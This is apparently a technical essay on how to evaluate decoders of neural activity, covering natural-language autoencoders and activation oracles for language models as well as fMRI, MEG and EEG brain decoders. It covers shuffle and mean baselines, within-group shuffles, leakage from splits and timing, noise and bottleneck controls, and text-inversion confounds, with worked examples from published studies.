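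This happens partly because the variants are so similar that the mean is already close to all of them. Suppose an NLA's only fault is an offset with a squared length of 0.05. Its error is half the mean's if the activations for different problems have a variance of 0.1, but ten times the mean's if the activations for variants of one problem have a variance of 0.005. The NLA would have this larger error even if it followed every change in price perfectly.

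However, an offset doesn't explain why Qwen's matched reconstructions did no better than the average reconstruction. The descriptions may have left out the number, or the reconstructor may have hardly responded to it. Denamganaï measured how a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B responds to small edits and found that changing one token in a description turned the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees on average, while the reconstructions were about 22 degrees away from the true activation. So a correct price in the description could have had little effect on the reconstruction. Putting the right number into each description by hand would show at which step it was lost.

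### One verbalizer on 28 layers

An independent replication of the NLA method shows how much a significance test depends on the control. A researcher trained an NLA on layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and applied it without retraining to activations from all 28 layers. The test covered 2,000 texts from web pages, Wikipedia, medical abstracts, code and Reddit.

One control gave the verbalizer a vector of random noise and used its description for the reconstruction. The other used the description of a different text's activation. The researcher applied Wilcoxon tests to both comparisons and adjusted for testing across 28 layers with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

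The NLA beat the random-vector control significantly at every layer, but it did not significantly beat the shuffle at layers 0, 1 and 27. Descriptions of real activations presumably lead to vectors that look roughly like activations, which is enough to beat a description of noise. At those three layers, the descriptions seem to have contained little that was specific to their own texts. With 2,000 texts, the test would almost certainly have detected a win rate of 55%, so any advantage there must have been small.

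With a sample this large, even a tiny effect can also be significant. In a one-sided sign test at the 5% level, winning 52% of 2,000 rows is enough. The decoder beat the shuffle significantly at layers 2 to 26, but the replication reports a positive FVE only for layers 10 to 25. At those layers, the cosine was above 0.50 and the true activation ranked among the ten closest out of 500 more than 40% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. Those scores are much better evidence of useful descriptions than the p-values.

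### Pairwise accuracy and retrieval

Instead of drawing one wrong target per row, we can compare each prediction with all of them. A row's pairwise accuracy is the share of wrong targets that lie further from the prediction than the right one does. If the right target ranks $R$ among $N$ candidates, with 1 being the closest, then

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = 1 - \frac{R-1}{N-1}.$$

The chance level is 50% for any number of candidates. Retrieval is stricter because it counts a row as correct only if the right target ranks first, or in the top ten. Its chance level falls as candidates are added.

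With 500 candidates, a pairwise accuracy of 95% means that, on average, about 25 of the 499 wrong targets are closer than the right one. If this happens on every row, the right target always ranks about 26th and the decoder never retrieves it. But the average would also be 95% if the right target ranked first on 95% of rows and last on the rest. Average pairwise accuracy can't distinguish these cases, so a report should also include the distribution of ranks or the share of rows on which the right target ranks first.

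Denamganaï also ran a retrieval test, which used each description to pick out its own activation from those of all 40 conversations. This succeeded 95% of the time, where chance is 2.5%. When one claim in the description was made false, the success rate was still 94.9%, so even this demanding test could barely detect a false claim.

Pairwise scoring also compares each true account only with false accounts of the same activation. A true account with a cosine of 0.6 wins if its rivals score 0.5, even though false accounts of another activation may score 0.7. Someone using the tool to decide whether a single account is true needs one threshold that works for all activations. To measure how well the scores support such a threshold, Denamganaï recommends pooling true and false accounts across conversations before comparing their scores.

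### What pairwise scores missed in brain decoding

Brain-decoding researchers found limits of pairwise accuracy before NLAs existed. In *From brain space to distributional space*, Minnema and Herbelot (2019) re-examined a decoder that Pereira and colleagues published in 2018. The decoder takes a scan of a person's brain, recorded while they see a word, and predicts the word's embedding, a vector of 300 numbers learned from how words occur together in text. The data cover 180 words and 16 participants.

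The table gives their results. Rank accuracy uses the formula above. $R^2$ is FVE calculated separately for each of the 300 numbers and then averaged.

| Predictions | Pairwise accuracy | Rank accuracy | $R^2$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Individual participants, average score | 0.76 | 0.73 | −0.46 |
| Individual participants, best score | 0.86 | 0.84 | −0.30 |
| Averaged over all participants | 0.93 | 0.91 | −0.06 |

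Averaging the predictions over participants brings $R^2$ close to zero, probably by removing noise that differs from person to person. The decoder still has a larger squared error than the mean, even though it wins 93% of the pairs. Pairwise and rank accuracy here depend on correlations, which ignore the length of a predicted vector, so predictions that are far too large or too small can still score well.

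The pairwise measure is also more lenient than the formula above. As Minnema and Herbelot interpret it, the measure takes two words and correlates each prediction with each target. The pair counts as correct if the highest of the four correlations belongs to a correct match, so one good prediction makes up for a bad one. Suppose half the words have excellent predictions and half have random ones. About three quarters of the pairs then include an excellent prediction, and half of the remaining pairs are correct by chance, so pairwise accuracy is about 88%, while rank accuracy would be 75%.

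Their main criticism is that a prediction can be closer to its own target than to the others and still be in the wrong place. They compared the ten nearest neighbours of each predicted vector with those of the true embedding, and only about two of the ten matched, even for the averaged predictions. The choice of words probably helped the pairwise score, because Pereira and colleagues had picked each word from a different region of the embedding space, and when targets are that far apart, even a rough prediction is often closer to its own target.

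Gauthier and Ivanova (2018), in *Does the brain represent words?*, raise a different objection. They predicted the sentence vectors of seven language systems from brain scans of people reading 384 sentences. The systems were built for tasks as different as translation and finding the image that matches a caption. The score was the average number of wrong sentences closer to the prediction than the right one, which is about 192 by chance. All the systems except one trained on sentiment beat chance. The best scored around 100, a pairwise accuracy of about 74%, and the top four did not differ significantly.

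Good ranks for vectors from both translation and caption-matching systems don't imply that the readers were translating the sentences and matching captions to images at the same time. Gauthier and Ivanova argue that the vectors of these systems overlap, and that you can't tell from a good rank which part of a vector the decoder recovered from the brain. They suggest dividing the features into sets, such as visual, syntactic and semantic ones, and measuring how much of the brain's response each set explains.

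## Margins that come from topics, duplicates and timing

A decoder that recovers only a passage's topic beats both the mean-prediction and shuffled-target baselines. Suppose the targets have a total variance of 1, with 0.4 between topics and 0.6 within them, and the decoder always outputs the average target for the passage's topic. Its predictions have a variance of 0.4 and a covariance of 0.4 with the targets. Its error is therefore $0.4 + 1 - 2 \times 0.4 = 0.6$, compared with 1 for the overall mean and 1.4 for randomly mismatched rows. That gives an FVE of 0.4 and a shuffle margin of 0.8, although the decoder can't distinguish between passages on the same topic.

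A within-group shuffle swaps targets only between rows that share a property, here the topic. Our decoder gives all passages on a topic the same prediction, so swapping their targets leaves its total error at 0.6. Predicting each topic's mean, the stricter constant described earlier, also gives an error of 0.6, so the decoder's margin over both baselines is zero. The table compares this decoder with one that also explains a quarter of the variance within topics.

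| Decoder recovers | Error | FVE | Margin over full shuffle | Margin over topic mean | Margin over within-topic shuffle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Topic only | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Topic and a quarter of the rest | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The covariance between predictions and targets is the sum of a between-topic part and a within-topic part. With many rows per topic, the full shuffle margin is twice the total covariance, and the within-topic margin is twice the within-topic part. For the better decoder, only 0.30 of the full margin of 1.10, or 27%, comes from differences within topics.

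### Choosing the groups

We can choose the groups by writing down what content the decoder should recover, then listing coarser properties that could explain the margin instead. If we claim that an NLA identifies the specific event in a news report, the list might include the report's topic, publisher and length, and the position of the token that supplied the activation. We then shuffle targets among examples that share each property and see how much of the margin remains.

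Controlling for one property at a time can leave a margin that comes from another. A decoder that uses only topic and length still has a positive margin when we shuffle targets within topics, because length helps it, and when we shuffle within length bands, because topic helps it. The margin disappears only when we swap targets between passages that match on both.

Matching on several properties quickly makes the groups small. A thousand passages divided among 20 topics, five length bands and five positions fall into 500 groups, averaging two passages each. Even if all the groups were equally common, about 135 passages would have no partner. Both the matched and the mismatched error should exclude these passages, since they could only be paired with themselves, which would put correct pairs into the baseline. The report should also state how many passages remain, because those come mostly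 from common groups and may be easier or harder than the excluded ones.

Small groups also limit the permutation test. Four groups of two rows allow only 16 arrangements, so even a perfect decoder can't get a p-value below 1/16.

Matching can also remove the differences in content that the decoder is meant to recover. If a decoder is meant to recover the sentiment of product reviews and we shuffle only among reviews with the same star rating, the partners have nearly the same sentiment. Even a decoder that recovers sentiment perfectly would then have a margin near zero. Grouping passages by the similarity of their embeddings has the same effect more gradually. As the number of clusters grows, the partners become more alike, until they are paraphrases of each other. I would therefore run several shuffles, from coarse to fine, and report the margin for each. The finest version changes a single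 fact in the correct text, as Denamganaï did with accounts of activations.

### Keeping near-copies apart

No shuffle of the test rows can detect a decoder that looks up answers memorised from near-copies in the training data, because a memorised target fits its own row better than any partner's target does, however closely the partners match. Splitting the data by group solves this by keeping all versions of a document together in either the training set or the test set.

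What counts as a copy depends on the data. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields, to identify which stretch of speech a person was hearing. Several participants heard the same stories, so a random split would put different people's responses to the same sentence in both the training and test sets. Zhang and colleagues split the data by what was heard, so all participants' responses to the same speech stayed in the same set.

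Splitting by document tests whether the decoder works on new documents about familiar topics, and splitting by topic tests whether it works on new topics. Splitting by time tests whether it works on earlier or later parts of a recording. None of these splits replaces the shuffle, because a decoder tested on new documents can still get its whole score by recovering only their topics.

A stricter split usually lowers the score, but not all of the drop comes from removing leakage. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark of recordings from mouse brains, alternates five-minute blocks of training, validation and test data, with 20-second gaps between them. Longer blocks reduce leakage between neighbouring moments, but they also make the task harder because activity drifts over a session, so the test data differ more from the training data.

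When the best split isn't obvious, researchers can compare several. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) does this for timers that track language switches and topic changes in a text. It estimates a plane in the model's activations for each timer, removes it, and measures how much of the above-chance decoding disappears. Removing the language timer's plane eliminated 84.5% with randomly split documents and 81.4% when the plane and the decoder came from different sentences of the same documents. For the topic timer, the losses were 58.4% and 53.6%. The conclusion that each plane carries much of its timer's signal therefore hardly depends on the split.

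### Forty clusters of images

Shared topics and near-copies inflated the results of systems that reconstruct images from brain scans. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two of these systems, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser. Both use regression to translate brain activity into features from CLIP, a network that represents images and captions in a common vector space. A diffusion model then generates an image from the predicted features.

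The systems' published results came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has about 30,000 brain samples per person. Shirakawa and colleagues plotted the CLIP features of the image captions and found only about 40 clusters, which they could label with single words such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". Training and test images came from the same clusters, and many test images had a training image with a similar subject and layout.

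On Deeprecon, a dataset whose designers had kept the object categories in training and test apart, the systems' reconstructions still looked realistic but were much less accurate. Even simple geometric shapes came out as realistic images that looked nothing like the originals. An older method called iCNN gave faithful reconstructions on both datasets, so poor brain recordings can't explain the failure.

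In a second test, Shirakawa and colleagues used only the original dataset. They divided its images into 40 clusters and predicted each cluster's features with a regression trained only on the other 39. For comparison, they trained on the same number of images without excluding the cluster. With the cluster excluded, accuracy at identifying the correct cluster was often 0%, below the 2.5% expected from guessing, with the predictions falling in the clusters used in training instead.

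Yet pairwise accuracy often stayed above 50%, since even a rough prediction can beat distant rivals, as in the word decoder that Minnema and Herbelot re-examined. Shirakawa and colleagues also work out how high pairwise accuracy can get without any detail. If there are $k$ equally common categories, a random rival comes from the same category with probability $1/k$. Suppose the decoder guesses at random within a category and picks the right image with probability $q$ when the rival is from another category. Its pairwise accuracy is

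$$\frac{1}{k}\times 0.5 + \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)q .$$

With $q = 1$, this is 75% for two categories and 98.75% for 40. Comparing each image only with other images from its own category would lower both figures to 50%.

The algebra of linear regression explains why the predictions stay close to the training clusters. For new brain activity $x$, a linear or ridge regression predicts

$$\hat y = \sum_i m_i(x)\, y_i ,$$

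where the $y_i$ are the training targets and the weights $m_i$ depend on $x$. Every prediction is therefore a weighted sum of training targets. If those targets form 40 tight clusters, the prediction is practically a mixture of 40 cluster averages, whatever the brain activity was. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse, and they warn that flexible nonlinear decoders may be even more prone to it.

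Because the possible outputs are limited, even meaningless input can produce a good-looking match. One study shuffled each voxel's values across the test images, which destroyed any link between the scans and the images. It then copied the selection procedure of StableDiffusionReconstruction, which generated five images per scan and kept the one most similar to the correct image. Some of the selected images looked convincing. Any control for such a system therefore has to go through the same selection.

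More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. In simulations with a fixed number of training examples, a regression trained on few clusters never identified a new one, while a regression trained on enough clusters identified new ones as reliably as familiar ones. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions. Otsuka (2025), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, proposes a diagnostic that measures how much the collapse limits predictions. It requires no brain data because the limit depends on the targets. Any part of a test target that no weighted sum of training targets can reproduce will be missing from the prediction. Otsuka also shows that selecting a few relevant inputs for each feature can reduce the error in small datasets.

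Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that the realistic images are mainly a blend of classification into familiar categories and invention by the diffusion model. One supporting test checked whether each prediction was closer to the features of its own test image than to those of any of the 8,859 training images. The success rate was almost zero for CLIP features and moderate for the features iCNN uses. This test is very demanding when the training set contains near-copies of the test images. A within-cluster shuffle would be a less demanding way to test whether the CLIP predictions distinguish one giraffe picture from another.

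### Random splits of brain recordings

In time series, neighbouring rows can leak information even when no two stimuli are alike. Brain scans taken a few seconds apart resemble each other because blood flow changes slowly. If a researcher assigns scans to training and test sets at random, most test scans have close neighbours in the training set. This is called a shuffled split. It randomises only which scans go into the test set and keeps every target with its own input, unlike the shuffles discussed so far.

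*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) showed how much such splits had inflated the results in one line of research. In this research, a language model's activations are the input and brain activity is the target. An influential 2021 study reported that GPT2-XL could predict all the explainable variance in one set of brain scans, and presented this as evidence that the brain, too, may work by predicting the next word. In that dataset, participants read passages of three or four sentences while a scanner recorded one image per sentence.

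Feghhi and colleagues built a competing input that contains no language. Each sentence gets its own column in a table, and a blur spreads some of its value to neighbouring sentences in the same passage, so sentences from different passages don't overlap. If sentence 2 is in the test set and sentences 1 and 3 are in training, the regression can predict roughly the average of the scans for sentences 1 and 3. The input is useless when the whole passage is in the test set.

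With shuffled splits, the wordless input predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL in both of the dataset's experiments. It accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 62.7% in the second. In a third dataset, recorded while people listened to stories, its score was over 100 times GPT2-XL's.

The mean-prediction baseline didn't reveal any of this, because Feghhi and colleagues measured every score against the training mean and the wordless input beat it. Shuffling the pairs would also have given a positive margin. A model retrained on individually shuffled targets would have scored near chance, because that shuffle also destroys the similarity between neighbouring scans.

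The leak also changed which GPT2-XL layers best predicted brain activity. The early and late layers did best with shuffled splits, but the middle layers did best when Feghhi and colleagues kept each passage whole. Across layers, the scores from the two kinds of split were negatively correlated (−0.93 and −0.76).

Keeping passages whole removes the leak, but a model can still use simpler properties of the text. With whole passages, GPT2-XL's average R² was only 0.03 in the first experiment and 0.04 in the second, and these averages are inflated because the researchers set negative values to zero before averaging over voxels. Sentence length, position in the passage and fixed word embeddings together accounted for 81% of what GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 90% in the second. For a GPT2-XL with random weights, length and position alone accounted for 98% and 100%. On the story-listening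 data, GPT2-XL did not predict any of the 60 brain regions significantly better than the mean after correction for multiple tests.

A later paper from the same group, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reaches similar conclusions with more models. Position and word rate (words per unit of time) performed competitively with trained models and fully explained the success of untrained ones. The paper acknowledges that many studies avoid these mistakes. *Open reviews* (2025) includes a peer review of the group's work that also limits the criticism of shuffled splits to a particular line of papers.

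Newer tools include better splits. *LITcoder* (2025), a software library for predicting brain activity, offers random splits, continuous blocks, and continuous blocks with the edges trimmed. On two story-listening datasets, random splits gave substantially higher scores than blocks, and trimming lowered the scores further. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) uses a version of the Brain-Score benchmark that keeps whole passages, stories or sentences together in three of its four datasets. The fourth still uses random splits, which are easier to defend because it consists of 1,000 separate six-word sentences.

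### Controls that keep the rhythm of the data

A shuffle for time series should break the link between input and target without destroying the smoothness of either. One option is a circular shift, which moves one whole series by a fixed amount and wraps the end round to the beginning. Another is to cut a story into blocks and shuffle the blocks within that story. Shuffling individual time points would turn a smooth series into noise, and the real input could outperform that control just by being smooth.

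*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) applies both, along with several other controls, including random features with the same autocorrelation as the real ones. It tests eight small language models on three sets of brain recordings, with test data held out in blocks. Only 67 of 432 combinations of dataset, model, layer and linguistic quantity passed the controls, all from the two datasets recorded with electrodes on or in the brain and none from the MEG data.

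Jia describes positive prediction as widespread before the matched controls, but I doubt even that, because only 5,541 of the 11,232 correlations between predicted and real activity were positive. That is 49%, about what we would expect if the features predicted nothing. The average correlations over participants were 0.006, 0.000 and 0.003 in the three datasets, and all three confidence intervals included zero.

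The comparison with the controls is biased in the other direction, against the real features. Jia compares each real score with the best of the available controls, and the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. If nine controls were all as good as the real features, the real features would come first only a tenth of the time. The average differences from the best control were negative in all three datasets (−0.067, −0.063 and −0.044), which could happen even if the models were as good as a typical control. Comparisons with one type of control at a time avoid this problem, but the models did little better in them. Four of the five that Jia displays averaged zero or less, and the advantage over circular shifts was only 0.002.

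### Word durations in overlapping windows

A decoder can also use the length of a recording to find the right answer. When Zhang and colleagues replaced MEG recordings of sentences with random noise of the same duration, a decoder still ranked the right answer first 66.3% of the time. It could use the length of the input, which was visible from the padding added to shorter recordings. Accuracy fell almost to chance once they used fixed-length windows and split the data by stimulus.

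With these corrections, the decoder picked the right three-second window of speech from 1,464 candidates 44% of the time when given real MEG. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the candidates to windows from the correct sentence, accuracy rose to 88%. This suggests that the decoder detects more than which sentence a person was hearing, although chance is also higher with fewer candidates. A decoder that detected only how far into the sentence a window began could also do well on this test, so a complementary test would compare windows at the same position in different sentences.

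Fixed windows introduce a different shortcut if the decoder processes several at once. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* found it in an influential system by d'Ascoli and colleagues that decodes the words people hear. The system cuts a three-second window from the recording at the start of each word and processes all the windows of a sentence together. Most words last much less than three seconds, so neighbouring windows share about 91% of their samples on average. By lining up the shared samples, the network can infer the time between the starts of two words, which has a correlation of 0.90 with the duration of the first. Duration helps narrow down which word was heard, since "the", for example, is much shorter than most words.

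The researchers tested whether the network relied on this by training it on an artificial signal of random pulses unrelated to the speech. They cut windows from the signal at the true word onsets, so the windows overlapped as they did in the real data. In another version, each window had its own signal, which removed the overlap. The table gives accuracy over the 50 most frequent words, with each word weighted equally, so chance is 2%.

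| Input to the decoder | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Real MEG, whole sentence together | 22.3% |
| Artificial signal with overlapping windows | 22.0% |
| Only the time between words | 22.9% |
| Real MEG, each word alone | 9.5% |
| Separate artificial signal for each window | 5.8% |

The artificial signal did almost as well as the brain signal. The score in the last row is probably above chance because the network still receives the number of words in the sentence and the position of each one. The fair measure of what the brain data contribute is therefore the 9.5% for single words, compared with 2% for guessing.

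The researchers kept recording sessions and stimuli separate between training and test data, but the timing shortcut works just as well on new speech. An ordinary shuffle would not have revealed the shortcut either, because shuffling also breaks the match between each target and its word's duration. Swapping targets only between words of similar duration would have shown how much of the accuracy came from something other than duration.

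The researchers ran the opposite shuffle, keeping the word but swapping its duration with that of another occurrence of the same word. The network's ten best guesses fitted the true duration better than the swapped one, so the network was responding to how long that occurrence lasted. The effect was much weaker when the network decoded words one at a time.

The original results of d'Ascoli and colleagues also support this. In two of their nine datasets, participants read words that were all shown for the same length of time, so timing gave no information about the words. Processing the whole sentence together improved results in the other seven datasets but not in these two.

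Decoding each word alone removes the shortcut, and the researchers then checked whether the remaining signal was real. They built 100 short sentences that a patient might need, using separate recordings of each word so that no two windows overlapped. The decoder combined five recordings per word, and a language model helped choose the most plausible sentence. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or extra words as a percentage of the correct sentence's length.

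With real brain data, the error rate was 36.6%. One control replaced each window with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance as real MEG at each sensor and time point, and its error rate was 97.1%. The other control shuffled the predictions from real recordings among the test words, and its error rate was 88.3%. The language model with no brain input had an error rate of 73.8%, lower than both controls, presumably because wrong evidence pulls the model away from plausible sentences. It is the stricter baseline, for much the same reason that the best constant is stricter than a shuffle. The margin over it is 37.2 points, compared with 51.7 over the shuffle.

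On the same sentences, the original network combined with the language model had an error rate of 79.4%, worse than the language model alone. This may be partly because the network had trained only on overlapping windows. But even after the researchers retrained it without overlaps, its accuracy on single words was no better than that of the decoder that processed each word separately.

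## Margins that come from the input text or the decoder's own knowledge

A decoder built on a language model or an image generator has its own knowledge, which can raise its margins over both baselines.

The decoder may get only a weak signal from the activation and fill in most of its output from its own knowledge, as in the first section's example of adding the year 1066 to the Battle of Hastings. When the added details are right, they improve its score against both the mean and a shuffle. Retrieval tests have the same weakness. Ten yes-or-no facts can distinguish 1,024 targets, so a decoder that gets only those ten bits from the activation could pick the right target out of a thousand every time.

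The decoder may also recover the input text from the activation (text inversion, from the first section) and work out the answer itself. Suppose we give an activation oracle the activation for "the Eiffel Tower" and ask which country the building is in. The model under study may have retrieved the country, in which case the oracle can read "France" from the activation. Or the oracle may recover only the words "Eiffel Tower" and supply the country from its own knowledge. If we swap in the activation for "the Colosseum", the answer changes to "Italy" either way, so the shuffle margin is the same. A within-group shuffle has the same problem if the texts within a group differ.

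Four controls test these explanations by changing what the decoder receives.

| Control | What the decoder receives | Meaning of a score close to the real decoder's |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The input text and the question | The test needs nothing from the activation beyond the text |
| Noise or no activation | Random numbers, or nothing | The score comes from prior knowledge, the question or leaked answers |
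| Untrained network | Activations from the same network with random weights | The score doesn't depend on what the network learned |
| Bottleneck | A few numbers computed from the activation | A small part of the signal is enough for this score |

A low control score is harder to interpret than a high one. A decoder trained on real activations may write nonsense when given noise because it was never trained on any, and then almost any decoder beats the control. Training a new decoder on noise gives a stricter control, because that decoder learns to make the best use of its prior knowledge. The architecture can also rule out some controls. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle rescales each activation to a set length, which is impossible for a vector of zeros, so its simplest control is to add nothing to the placeholder tokens.

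### EEG and random noise

The noise control changed how researchers viewed work on turning EEG (electrical activity recorded from the scalp) into text. In 2022, Wang and Ji published a system that fed EEG recordings of people reading into BART, a pretrained language model, which then wrote out the sentence. Their evaluation used teacher forcing, meaning that the model received the correct previous words before predicting each word.

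Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, trained this system on either EEG or random noise, then tested each version on both. The table gives BLEU-1 scores for one of their two sets of reading tasks. BLEU-1 measures the share of the output's words that appear in the correct sentence.

| Training input | Test input | BLEU-1 with correct previous words | BLEU-1 without them |
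|---|---|---:|---:|
| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.7 | 14.2 |

Giving the models the correct previous words (teacher forcing) nearly tripled the score, whereas real EEG added nothing. In one example, the model trained on EEG and the model trained on noise wrote the same garbled sentence. Without teacher forcing, the models often began with "He was", whatever the person had been reading. The only hint of a benefit from EEG came from a version built on another language model, T5. Without teacher forcing, it scored 16.6 on EEG and 15.4 on noise, but a T5 trained on noise scored 16.0 on EEG.

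Shuffled pairing would have missed the problem, because teacher forcing builds each output partly from the words of its own sentence. The output therefore fits that sentence much better than any other, even if the decoder has only ever received noise instead of EEG. Swapping the EEG recordings before decoding, while keeping the correct previous words, would have revealed the problem, because the outputs would hardly have changed.

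Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the noise test with eight models on the same reading data and again found no statistically detectable difference between EEG and noise. They then recorded a dataset in which two people silently recalled sentences over eight days, repeating each sentence 4 or 16 times. On this dataset, the models predicted each sentence's embedding instead of its words. The correlation between predicted and true embeddings was 0.09 to 0.17 with EEG, depending on the model, and 0.01 to 0.07 with noise.

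This is better evidence than the earlier scores, but the noise floor is doubtful. Each of the eight models has exactly the same reported noise correlation on the new dataset as on the old one, although the sentences differ. Zhang and colleagues may have reused the old scores, in which case the true floor on the new data could be higher.

The models may also have learned to recognise familiar sentences, because the training and test sessions used the same ones. Adding training sentences that were absent from the test set brought no further gain. When the models had to write text without help, they scored hardly better with EEG than with noise. The model with the highest correlation had a BLEU-1 of 16.2 with EEG and 16.0 with noise. The study gives some evidence that EEG carries information about which familiar sentence a person is recalling, but not that these models can write out a new one.

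### How few numbers a reconstruction needs

A decoder can beat noise and still use very little of its input. In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this with a bottleneck, a learned linear map that reduces a brain scan to a chosen number of values and passes only those values to the rest of the system. They trained a separate bottleneck for each size.

One of the systems was Brain-Diffuser, discussed in the previous section for its problems with familiar image clusters. It normally uses about 14,000 voxels. With only 50 values, it kept 75% of its performance on DreamSim (a measure of how similar images look to people), 89% on pixel correlation, 95% on CLIP similarity and 100% on SSIM (a measure of local structure). The 50 values were themselves partly redundant, since about 16 directions accounted for 95% of their variance.

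Fifty numbers can still hold a lot of information. Even sixteen independent numbers, each with eight distinguishable levels, give 48 bits, far more than it takes to label every image in the dataset. The bottleneck therefore shows how much of the recording's variety the system needs, but it can't show how much of the picture came from the generator.

Mayo and colleagues recommend reporting a floor and a ceiling alongside a decoder's score. They obtain the floor by training the system on random numbers instead of brain scans, and the ceiling by giving the generator the features of the correct image. For Brain-Diffuser, the floor for CLIP similarity was about 0.48 and the ceiling about 0.88, so a score of 0.68 would be about halfway between them.

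Small bottlenecks already contained most of the available information about brightness, contrast and edges, while information about the main object's category kept increasing as the bottlenecks grew. A decoder that recovers only brightness and contrast could have a positive margin on every image, so a claim that a decoder recovers objects needs a score that measures object recovery.

The method is less informative when the original score is poor. A system that decodes language from brain scans needed 1,000 values to keep half its performance on BERTScore, and kept only 20% on METEOR, another measure of text overlap. Its full scores were close to the noise floor, so it had little performance to lose, and it is hard to estimate how many values it needs. These results therefore don't show that it makes richer use of the brain data than Brain-Diffuser.

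Learning a bottleneck requires retraining part of the decoder for each bottleneck size. For an NLA, an approximation that takes less compute would be to keep only the largest principal components of the activation, the directions along which activations vary most. This can give misleading results if the content of interest lies in a direction with little variance.

### Questions that the text already answers

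For text inversion, the obvious control is to give a language model the text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* on two methods that preceded activation oracles. Patchscopes copies one token's activation into a second prompt and has a model continue that prompt, usually without training. LIT (Latent Interpretation Tuning) fine-tunes a model to answer questions about the activations of all the input tokens.

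The questions were about facts such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or a star's constellation. The same model produced the activations and interpreted them, and a response counted as correct if the answer appeared in its first 20 tokens. The table gives average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
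| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Neither method beat the text, even though Patchscopes had many attempts at each question. It produced one output for every layer into which it copied the activation, and a correct answer in any of them counted. With activations from layer 15 and a single attempt, its average on Llama fell to about 0.10.

LIT could have matched the text's scores in two ways. It could have recovered the word "Japan" from the activations and supplied the currency from the decoder's own knowledge, or it could have read a currency that Llama had already looked up. Both give the same output, so the equal scores don't prove that LIT was inverting the text, and high accuracy on these questions is no evidence that it read a looked-up answer. LIT did significantly better than the text on athletes' sports with Llama (0.84 against 0.76), but worse with Ministral (0.78 against 0.83).

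Li and colleagues then showed that inversion is feasible by training a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations at layer 15. They gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama, which averaged 0.64 over the six kinds of fact, the same as LIT and the original text. The activations therefore held enough of the input's wording to answer the questions without anything the model had added.

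### People who exist only in the training data

Separating the two routes requires information that the target model has and the decoder lacks. Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, including a country, a favourite food and a favourite sport, and fine-tuned the target model on these people's biographies. The decoder had no access to the biographies.

The dataset had three versions. In the original, the attributes fitted stereotypes about each person's name, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time. The text-only model reached 36% by guessing from the names alone. In the second version, the attributes were reassigned among the people before the target model was trained, which removed the link with names. LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. In the third, both the names and the attributes were made up, and every method scored zero on all six attributes.

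The decoders may also have scored zero because they could not write a made-up word, even if the activation identified it. A simple probe only has to choose among at most ten values for each attribute. On a larger dataset of made-up people, it scored between 0.18 and 0.38, where guessing evenly among ten values would score 0.10. So the activations may not have held much of this information in an accessible form, which makes the zeros weaker evidence against the decoders.

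The reverse experiment is more convincing. The decoder learned about the made-up people and the target model didn't, so the target's activations couldn't contain the facts. LIT still averaged 0.27 over the six attributes, compared with 0.24 when both models had learned the facts. Patchscopes likewise scored 0.37 when only the decoder had learned them and 0.35 when both models had.

Lucky guesses explain part of these scores, but probably not all of them. The decoder seems to have recovered the person's name and answered from its own memory. Swapping activations between people would then lower its accuracy, giving it a positive shuffle margin for facts that the model under study never learned.

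Using an unrelated model as the decoder would also separate the decoder's knowledge from that of the model being interpreted, but the methods barely work with such a decoder. When Ministral interpreted Llama's activations, LIT's accuracy was between 0 and 0.20 on the ordinary factual questions.

### AObench and identical tokens

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) released AObench in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. It is a set of eleven tests for activation oracles, designed to limit the effect of text inversion. One test takes activations from the same tokens preceded by different text and checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that recovers only those tokens would give the same answer both times.

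This test is good at detecting paraphrases of nearby words, but it doesn't fully rule out inversion, because activations also carry information about earlier text. An oracle could recover that text and change its answer to match. A changed answer can also be wrong, so the test needs a correctness score too.

The same concern shaped the new training data. A language model splits a written chain of reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that should be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing the older conversational dataset with this one raised the oracle's score on AObench from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and further changes brought it to 0.435. A good reader might still predict where the reasoning is heading, so the questions have to be tested on a model that sees only the text to check whether they can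 be answered from the text alone.

Another AObench test concerns backtracking, when a model abandons its line of reasoning. Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack, and graded its answers out of 5. The oracle averaged 1.26 when given only the last token's activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. As a baseline, they gave Qwen3-8B the full text and asked it the same question. The oracle matched this baseline with about 20 activations and beat it with 50, so an evaluation that used only one activation would have underestimated the oracle.

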